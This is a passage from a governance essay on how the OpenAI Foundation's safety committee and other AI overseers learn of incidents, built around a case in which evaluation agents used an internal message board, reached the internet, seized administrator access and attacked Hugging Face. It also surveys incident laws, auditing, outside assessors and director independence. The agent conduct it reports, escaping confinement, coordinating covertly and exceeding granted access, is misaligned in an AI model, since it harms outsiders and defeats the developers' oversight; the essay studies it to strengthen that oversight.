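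The best time to alert the SSC was late May, when somebody at OpenAI had already seen both the agents' messages and their unauthorized use of the internet. With a 24-hour reporting deadline, the SSC would have learned of both about 45 days before the attack. Its members might not have understood the messages any better than the team did, but they could have asked why an agent in a supposedly offline job was online and who was fixing it.

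On June 27, staff responding to an alert from a security tool traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and decided it could continue. That decision looks much worse beside the observation from May than it may have looked in isolation, and a chair who had received both reports could have connected them. OpenAI acknowledged that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to its incident leaders when they dealt with the crash on July 5, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen the message board.

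A rule requiring staff to send warnings to the board would have helped here even if no director had read them closely, because somebody would have had to keep a single list of such events. The incident leaders could have read that list.

The crash gave OpenAI stronger evidence but less time to act on it. Responders found that agents had obtained administrator access, so they took the system offline, removed the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8. If the SSC had needed to approve the restart, it could have asked why the agents had obtained that access. But a delay would only have postponed the attack unless someone had used the extra days to find the remaining weakness.

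The break-in was over by July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had touched its data. A new alert came on July 19, and OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on July 20 and disclosed the link on July 21. If OpenAI had checked its own tests immediately after the July 16 announcement, it might have found the connection up to four days sooner. During those four days, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

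These triggers benefit from hindsight, and nobody in April would have drawn up exactly this list. But some of them need no special foresight, because a test that is supposed to be offline has plainly gone wrong if an agent gets online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several of the later warnings. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

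OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is enough time for engineers to stop a job, but very little for a committee of part-time directors to do anything useful. Two weeks' warning on June 27, based on facts that staff already had, would have helped the SSC far more.

### What the SSC knew

The public record does not show whether anyone told the SSC about the events of May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee as the incidents came to light, and what the committee did in response.

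OpenAI's account of the SSC's role begins after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on the new infrastructure controls and their effects, and that the committee would oversee the review. A week later it promised to go through the completed review with the SSC and with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders. According to the technical report, the response teams reported regularly to executive leadership, and the investigation and repairs were "subject to review" through the company's safety governance processes.

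It is still possible that the SSC heard in June and agreed that the test should continue. That would be a failure of judgment and would call for a different remedy. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date the committee first heard of each event in the table.

However, the written procedures give little reason to assume an earlier warning. Under the incident response plan in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff assess how severe an event is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The incident section does not mention the board or the SSC. The framework says the SSC will see material updates to the framework itself, but it does not say the committee will be told about incidents.

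After the attack, OpenAI began writing a better escalation protocol. It will name the teams that must respond and the model behaviors that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. These behaviors are observable, and the list would have covered most of what happened in May and June. But the published outline does not specify when staff must refer a matter to the SSC. OpenAI should require them to notify the SSC's chair within a set number of hours.

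### What the law requires companies to pass on

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, contains the most direct rule on what directors must hear from staff. It requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. According to the bill summary on Plural Policy, a legislation tracker, a report must concern either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The employee needs only a good-faith belief. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must give the person who reported a monthly update, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Reports need not be shared with officers or directors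 they implicate, according to Mondaq's reprint of that alert.

This bypass is guaranteed to reach the directors, which Boeing's staff lacked, but it is slow and narrow. If an engineer had used the channel in late May 2026, the report might have reached the directors weeks after the attack and still met OpenAI's quarterly deadline. The channel is open only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who found the agents' messages might not have qualified. Someone who sees odd behavior without understanding it also may not believe that it shows a catastrophic risk.

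The reports may also not reach the SSC. The act refers to the developer's officers and directors, and OpenAI's framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC, the operating company, as responsible for complying. The act does not clearly entitle Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, to see what employees have reported, though OpenAI is free to show them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give that body assurance that the company's risk management is adequate. The code does not set a deadline for telling directors about an incident. OpenAI has given this oversight role to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited.

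The code is stricter about reporting to the authorities. Signatories should send the EU's AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the rules mainly concern models on the European market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the rules may well cover its role.

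New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. Developers must report incidents to a state office, but the act does not require anyone to tell the directors.

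When the 72-hour period starts matters more than how long it is. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, under which the period starts once the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. On June 27, OpenAI's staff reviewed the evidence and concluded that they could continue, so the period would not have started.

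The definition of an incident can also be an obstacle to escalation. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. In California, for instance, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", and an oversight body should hear about warning shots before anyone is hurt.

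A board that relied on these laws would therefore learn too little and learn it too late. The SSC's contract with OpenAI could set lower thresholds than any of these laws do, and require the company to copy the whole committee on every employee report and every notice to a regulator when it is made.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

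OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information and broke its trust. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on October 9, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

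The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking a story about the Astra model to *The Information*. They also mention rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

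Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it often has legal reasons to say little about why. The letter suggests the dispute is partly about what the rules were. It acknowledges that Balesni shared material with outsiders after removing sensitive details, and says the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". If so, OpenAI dismissed people under rules that were still unclear to the people who had to follow them.

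Colleagues who watched a security guard walk Korbak out of the building may become more cautious, whatever the reason for his removal. The letter warns that staff are now afraid to speak, and escalation depends on their willingness to pass on bad news. The letter also asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, to keep its promise to embed independent auditors, and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor.

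SB 53 might not have protected them. It bars retaliation against covered employees who take qualifying concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. It is also debatable whether the SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, counts as inside the company, so OpenAI should promise in writing that any employee may contact the SSC without permission.

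The three wrote to the committee after they had lost their jobs, when it could no longer do much for them. A better rule would require OpenAI to notify the SSC's chair before dismissing anyone working on an investigation the committee oversees. The committee would not get a veto, because that could let an employee who had leaked secrets use a safety complaint to avoid dismissal. The company could still cut off the employee's access to its systems immediately. But the chair could have the committee's own lawyers read the file and tell the remaining staff whether the evidence supported the stated reason.

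### Too many alerts

A rule that sends everything to the board also fails. Directors who receive forty warnings a week will soon skim them, and the important one will look like the others. The *Caremark* line of cases makes this worse. Executives can protect themselves by passing on every doubtful item and later saying that the board knew, while directors take on legal risk with each warning they receive but do not act on.

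Rare dangers also produce mostly false alarms, even with good monitoring. Imagine a developer that runs a million agent tasks a month, of which ten are truly dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. The chance that a given alert is real is then

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The directors would have to read more than a hundred alerts to find one that mattered. If staff reviewed the alerts first, discarding 99% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the real ones, a manageable 19 or so would reach the committee each month, and nearly half would be real. But staff would also discard one real alert in ten, and they may have discarded one on June 27.

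No filter setting removes both problems, so the SSC needs two streams of reports. Staff should report a handful of events to the chair within 24 hours, with no discretion to filter them out. I would start with three: an agent reaching the internet from an offline job, an agent taking control of a company system, and harm to an outsider. Everything else can wait for a monthly summary that gives the number of alerts, the number that staff closed without stopping the job, and a short account of the closest calls. Internal auditors could reopen a random sample of the closed alerts and report their findings to the committee.

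The list of triggers will need adjusting. If the chair gets more than about ten urgent notices a month, the triggers are too loose or the company has a serious problem, and the committee should find out which. Six months without a notice is harder to interpret, so the committee could then run an unannounced drill to see whether a notice arrives within a day.

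## Technical competence: directors, staff and outside advisers

An urgent notice helps an oversight body only if someone there can understand it. Suppose the SSC's chair hears that an agent reached the internet during a job that was meant to run offline, and that engineers have since fixed the problem. The committee must judge whether the engineers' explanation fits the evidence and whether the fix will keep working.

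A board can get technical knowledge from its own members, from staff who answer to it, or from outside advisers. Only directors can vote, so their own knowledge matters most when the board makes a decision. A director who has trained models can notice an evasive answer and press the point during the meeting. Staff can spend three weeks on one set of test results, and they remember what management promised months earlier. Outside advisers can provide specialists for whom a small board would not have enough work all year, and they know how other developers handle the same problem. They can also publish under their own names, which employees rarely can.

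Directors, staff and outside advisers are poor substitutes for one another as sources of technical competence. An expert director with ten hours to spare cannot check a training run, and even an excellent staff report has no effect unless at least one director understands it well enough to act on it.

### Expert directors and risk at banks

The best-known evidence from banking is discouraging about the obvious remedy, appointing directors who know the business. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson studied the independent directors of American banks before and during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They counted a director as a financial expert if, for example, he or she had worked in banking, run a company's finances or taught finance. They compared the share of experts on each board with the bank's risk, measured from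 its balance sheet and share price.

Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the financial crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks in those years and much worse during the crisis. Minton and colleagues concluded that the experts backed the risks because these looked good for shareholders at the time. The data did not support another possible explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve risky plans.

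Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with financial experience. They mainly measured a bank's risk by its tail risk, the average loss on its shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

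Banks that scored high before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The two findings fit together once directors' goals come into the picture. Imagine a bank that can buy securities that earn an extra $2 billion in 19 years out of 20 and lose $60 billion in the twentieth. Shareholders can lose only the $10 billion they have invested, and creditors or taxpayers bear the rest. The expected yearly gain, in billions of dollars, is

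for shareholders: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4

for everyone: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 60 = −1.1

Expertise makes a director better at pursuing whatever goal the job sets. An expert working for the shareholders can see that the securities are a good bet and votes for them, while a director who doesn't understand them may vote against them out of nervousness. A risk officer's goal is to prevent the $60 billion loss, so in that job expertise helps to prevent it. Ellul and Yerramilli's index counts expertise only on a committee whose task is to watch risk.

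Neither study proves cause and effect. A cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and lend carefully, without the officer causing the careful lending. Both studies also rely heavily on evidence from one crisis.

Like banks, AI developers sell products that are hard for outsiders to judge, make their profits early, and could cause a disaster that would fall largely on people who own no shares. But banks have decades of data on loan losses, and government examiners check their risk models. No one has a comparable record of how often a frontier model escapes from a test, so a chief risk officer at an AI developer would have much less to measure.

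Unlike the bank directors, members of the SSC must ignore profit when they decide about safety. By the logic above, adding expertise should make them more careful, at least if they take that duty seriously. Directors of the PBC weigh profit on everything else, and a new director who has spent a career selling AI products could make that board less careful.

### Which expertise the overseers have

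The SSC has unusual technical strength for a part-time committee. Kolter is a professor of machine learning. When OpenAI described the committee in September 2024, the members also included Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They brought expertise in security and law, but nobody on the committee had made a career of studying how models come to pursue the wrong goals.

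Paul Christiano brought technical knowledge to OpenAI's board in September 2026, though his other roles raise questions about his independence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

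Anthropic's overseers have less of this expertise. Of the three trust-appointed directors serving in October 2026, one had led Netflix, one had managed Microsoft's finances and one, Vas Narasimhan, had run a drug company. Narasimhan's experience may be more useful than it looks, since drug companies constantly have to decide whether trial evidence is good enough to proceed. But none of the three is an AI researcher, and Christiano left the trust in 2024. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who joined the trust in 2026, can follow a technical argument but has to rely on the directors to act on it.

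A single expert can also make the other members lazy. If four directors defer to Christiano on alignment, the committee in effect has one vote on the subject, and it loses that vote when he is ill or has to recuse himself. The committee needs at least two members who know enough to disagree about a technical result, so that the rest can hear the argument.

### Internal audit

Ellul and Yerramilli's findings suggest that a board benefits from having people inside the company whose job is to find problems. The usual way to provide them is internal audit, a team of employees who check whether the company's risk management and controls work and who report to the board rather than to senior management. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should adopt internal audit instead of inventing something new.

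The argument relies on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the researchers who train and test models would be the first line, responsible for the risks they create. Safety and security staff would be the second line, helping the researchers and challenging them. Internal audit is the third line. It does not run tests or approve models, so it can judge the other teams without judging its own work.

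An auditor could have found one weakness behind the Hugging Face attack without understanding any of the messages the agents exchanged. Comparing the list of evaluations with the list of monitored jobs would have shown that the reasoning monitors were not running on the evaluations involved. This is dull work that needs patience more than brilliance, and it is the sort of check that a research team rushing to finish an evaluation will skip.

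According to Schuett, internal audit would give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, expose practices that don't work, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Studies of other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But many of the risks in those studies are well understood, and an auditor trained in accounting may not know how a model can hide an ability during a test.

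Schuett concedes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. The last limit is the most serious at a frontier developer, because auditors who know only the written policy will confirm that a safety test took place and miss that it was a poor test. An audit team should therefore include a few people who have trained or attacked models, perhaps on two-year rotations so that their skills stay current.

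Experts were already recommending such arrangements before the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. Earlier that year, Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Most respondents agreed with nearly all of the 50 practices listed, which included internal audit, a chief risk officer and a risk committee of the board. A board could adopt all three without appointing anyone who can understand an evaluation report. The survey is a useful record of what specialists thought sensible at the time, but agreeing committed respondents to nothing, and few of the practices had yet had a serious test at an AI developer.

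Internal auditors normally report to a board's audit committee. According to Not For Private Gain, the 2025 agreements require the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation to have an Audit and Risk Committee. An ordinary audit team would therefore send its findings there and not to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board. Safety findings should go to both committees at the same time. The SSC should also have a say in hiring, paying and dismissing the head of audit, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to soften findings.

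Anthropic will have to decide for itself whether to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not.

The second line matters too, because auditors need a safety organization to check. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different risks. That may work well, but the SSC should know who, apart from Jain, combines what the teams know, since the attack on Hugging Face grew out of facts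 that separate teams had not put together.

### Who works for the SSC

The most important open question about the SSC is whether its part-time members have any help. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had no publicly known oversight staff, but it was written by campaigners who were looking for faults. The lack of public evidence is also only weak evidence that the members have no help, because OpenAI may have lent the committee people without announcing it.

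*Not For Private Gain* did find that the Foundation had hired people for its grants and general operations. This fits Bret Taylor's description of the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization". Since the Foundation announces its grant officers, it would have little reason to keep a safety analyst secret.

The PBC must supply the Foundation with people and resources, which gives the SSC a strong claim to staff. But employees on loan from the PBC will return to managers who set their pay and promotions. An analyst who has spent a year finding fault with a research team may also be reluctant to apply for a job on that team later.

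The SSC has since gained an expert member, Christiano, and will receive findings from outside assessors, but neither change gives it staff of its own.

The Foundation would do better to employ the analysts itself. A team of five could consist of two people who have trained large models, a security specialist, an investigator who is good at interviewing, and a lawyer. At a generous average of $1 million each, they would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.0025% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. The PBC would still have to supply desks, computing power and access, which could be the most useful way for it to fulfill its duty.

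The SSC should choose these people, because its judgment will depend on them. A full-time secretary to the committee could manage them, collect urgent notices, follow up on unanswered requests and keep the list of past incidents. The Foundation had no chief executive in September 2026, so without a secretary the staff would have nobody to report to between meetings.

The analysts risk becoming a second management team, redoing safety work and arguing with engineers about details. One reason to keep the team small is that five people can't redo much. They would be most useful thoroughly checking a few claims that a decision depends on.

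### One release and a director's year

Suppose a conscientious member of the SSC, working without staff, gives OpenAI 300 hours a year, or nearly 38 working days. If 150 hours go to the rest of the two boards' business and 50 to incidents, training runs and safety policy, 100 remain for releases. With ten important releases a year, the member has ten hours for each.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, used here as a stand-in for the evidence behind a major release, is 186 pages long. At three minutes a page, a director would need 9.3 hours to read it once. If the director had ten hours in total, that would leave 42 minutes to think, consult colleagues and vote. A summary would take less time to read, but management would decide what went into it. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee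 will probably first see the evidence as management presents it.

Checking the evidence behind such a report takes far longer. Suppose a model misbehaves in one transcript in every thousand. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example in a random sample, a reader needs n transcripts, where

1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 3,000

At five minutes each, that comes to 250 hours. The five members of the SSC have only 50 hours between them for the release, while one full-time analyst could do the work in about six weeks.

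Sampling also fails for behavior much rarer than that. After Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search confirmed four incidents and found no others as severe. People could not realistically have read that many transcripts, so overseers will often have to rely on an AI model to review the evidence about AI models.

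If the company's own model reads the transcripts, it may share the faults it is checking for. In Anthropic's Risk Report, Claude reviews the risk assessment, which is interesting but not an independent opinion. The SSC's analysts could run a competitor's model on the same transcripts, inside OpenAI's secure systems, and read the cases where the two models disagree. They should also plant a few known examples of bad behavior to see how many each model misses.

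### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Companies have long paid or invited outsiders to test their models, usually through the interface customers use or with a little more access. Embedded assessors work inside the company and see material that outsiders normally can't. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

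Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire are doing rather different jobs. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can be valuable, but a board should not count it as a check on management.

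Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

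OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the public report. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though internal models were responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce can still tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

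OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. This helps the committee because it gives the directors a technical opinion that management did not write. To use it, they would need staff with time to study it.

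NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

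The rule about employees is the most worrying for an oversight body. An engineer who wants to explain privately why a test is useless will hesitate if the company has to join the conversation. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Restricting publication makes some sense because gossip can be wrong, but that is a poor reason to keep the same information from the SSC, which could investigate a rumor before anyone published it.

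Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix a problem before publication. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. The delay should apply only to the public. The SSC should get the finding the same day as management, while it can still affect a release.

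None of these assessments informed the decision to release Astra in September, which OpenAI made before the program began.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has used METR in several ways, and the terms of each arrangement matter a great deal. In March 2026, it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

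The October review covered the larger question of whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so the company's management had in effect briefed the reviewers in writing. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it did neither.

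Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A director who read only their conclusion would have learned that outside experts agreed with management, but would have missed that this agreement might not outlast the next jump in capabilities.

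On October 15, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that employees could talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the inspection. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes under this agreement, but it can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architectures.

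Three weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a disagreement that a board should care about.

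For this work, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had relied on. The earlier October review had needed no redactions. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but more of it is secret, so the public has to take more on trust and it becomes more important to have an overseer who can read the full version.

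| | Transluce at OpenAI | METR's October review | METR's November assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who engages the reviewer | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What the reviewer sees | Some models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Anthropic's internal report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Company's control over publication | Can request redactions, and nothing may appear on internal-only models | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Could redact anything non-public, and removed much of the key evidence |
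| Who gets the full findings | The SSC | Everyone | Anthropic |

It is unclear whether Anthropic's directors and trustees see METR's unredacted work. They should, and METR should be able to reach the trustees without asking management. METR has traditionally relied on donations rather than fees from developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Even a financially independent evaluator is under some pressure, because it may lose the access its work depends on if it annoys a developer.

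Even so, outside review can improve what management knows. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August because they had to organize material to share with METR, which had not yet examined anything. The transcripts led the company to the fourth incident.

### Reviews that the overseers commission

Management hired every one of these reviewers and set the scope of their work. An oversight body that can only read such reviews will get good answers, but only to the questions management was willing to ask. The SSC should therefore commission at least one review a year itself, on a subject that management does not choose, and pay for it with the Foundation's money.

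The contract with the PBC would have to guarantee the reviewer access to data, or the company could approve the project and then withhold the data it needs. The company could still reject an individual on security grounds, but it would have to give the SSC its reasons, and the SSC could propose someone else. Reviewers should brief the directors without executives in the room, at least for the first half hour.

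An outside reviewer could start by checking closed alerts, as the auditors do. The SSC's own staff could draw 200 alerts from the past six months, and the reviewer would use the original logs to decide again whether each job should have continued.

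## Independence: which ties matter

A director is independent if they have no ties that would bias their judgment on the matter at hand. Independence therefore depends on the decision, since a tie that is trivial in one vote can be overwhelming in another. Suppose a reviewer concludes that engineers should have stopped a job months ago. Acting on that finding may delay a product, embarrass the chief executive or lower the company's value, and a director who stands to lose from any of these has a reason to explain the finding away.

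A director might own $50 million of shares in a data-center company. If the board delays one model by two weeks, those shares might lose 0.01% of their value, or $5,000, which is probably too little to sway someone that wealthy. If the board endorses a six-month pause across the industry, they might lose 20%, or $10 million. This director can vote on the delay but should stay out of the decision about the pause.

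It also matters whom a director is independent of.

| Independent of | What would compromise it | Where it matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | A job, a fee or a friendship that depends on the chief executive | Dismissal and pay |
| Investors | A stake in the company's share price | Delaying a profitable model |
| The AI industry | A fortune or career that depends on AI's growth | A long pause, or support for strict laws |
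| A sister board | Duties to another organization with different interests | Disputes between the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC |

An overseer can have one kind of independence without the others. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they have little to gain from a rising share price, but they consult the company when choosing new trustees.

### What the stock exchanges count

American stock exchanges mostly test independence from management. Under Nasdaq's rules, directors are not independent if, in the past three years, the company has employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months, apart from directors' fees. The company's board must also decide that a director has no other relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. Neither Nasdaq nor the New York Stock Exchange disqualifies a director for owning shares, even though a large shareholder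 may strongly want a model released.

The stock exchanges' independence rules allow large business ties. Suppose an AI developer with revenue of $30 billion sells to a bank with revenue of $20 billion, and the bank's chief executive sits on the developer's board. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the developer's revenue, so the bank could spend $1.5 billion a year before its chief executive was automatically ruled out as independent. The New York Stock Exchange's limit is 2% of the bank's revenue, or $400 million. Few customers would reach either figure.

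Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule that a majority of directors be independent, but its audit committee must still be independent. A newly listed company has up to a year to fill that committee. OpenAI is not listed, so its obligations come from the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general.

### Friends, colleagues and donors

Delaware judges have sometimes considered more than financial ties when deciding whether directors are independent. In *In re Oracle* (2003), stockholders accused several directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares while they knew of disappointing results that were not yet public. Oracle asked two new directors, both professors at Stanford, to investigate. They wrote a report of more than a thousand pages and recommended dropping the case.

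Neither professor had a financial interest in the outcome, but both had ties to the accused directors through Stanford. One director was a fellow Stanford professor who had once taught one of the investigators. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and was considering giving much more. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, refused to accept the committee's recommendation because it had not shown that stockholders could rely on its judgment without checking it. He wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", and that people may hesitate to accuse a colleague or benefactor of fraud even when they have no money at stake. He did not find that the professors had acted dishonestly, and they had probably been right, since he later ruled for the accused directors.

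In *Oracle*, the investigators had to prove their own independence. Directors are normally presumed independent, and the Delaware Supreme Court decided in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004) that ordinary friendship and moving in the same social circles were not enough to overcome that presumption. Stronger ties can be enough. In the Blue Bell case about contaminated ice cream, the court doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the family that ran the company. The family had also helped to get a college building named after him.

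In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made such arguments harder to win. If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the exchange's independence test, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. Stockholders can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Friendship can still count, but stockholders need more evidence of it at the start of a lawsuit, before they have usually been able to gather much.

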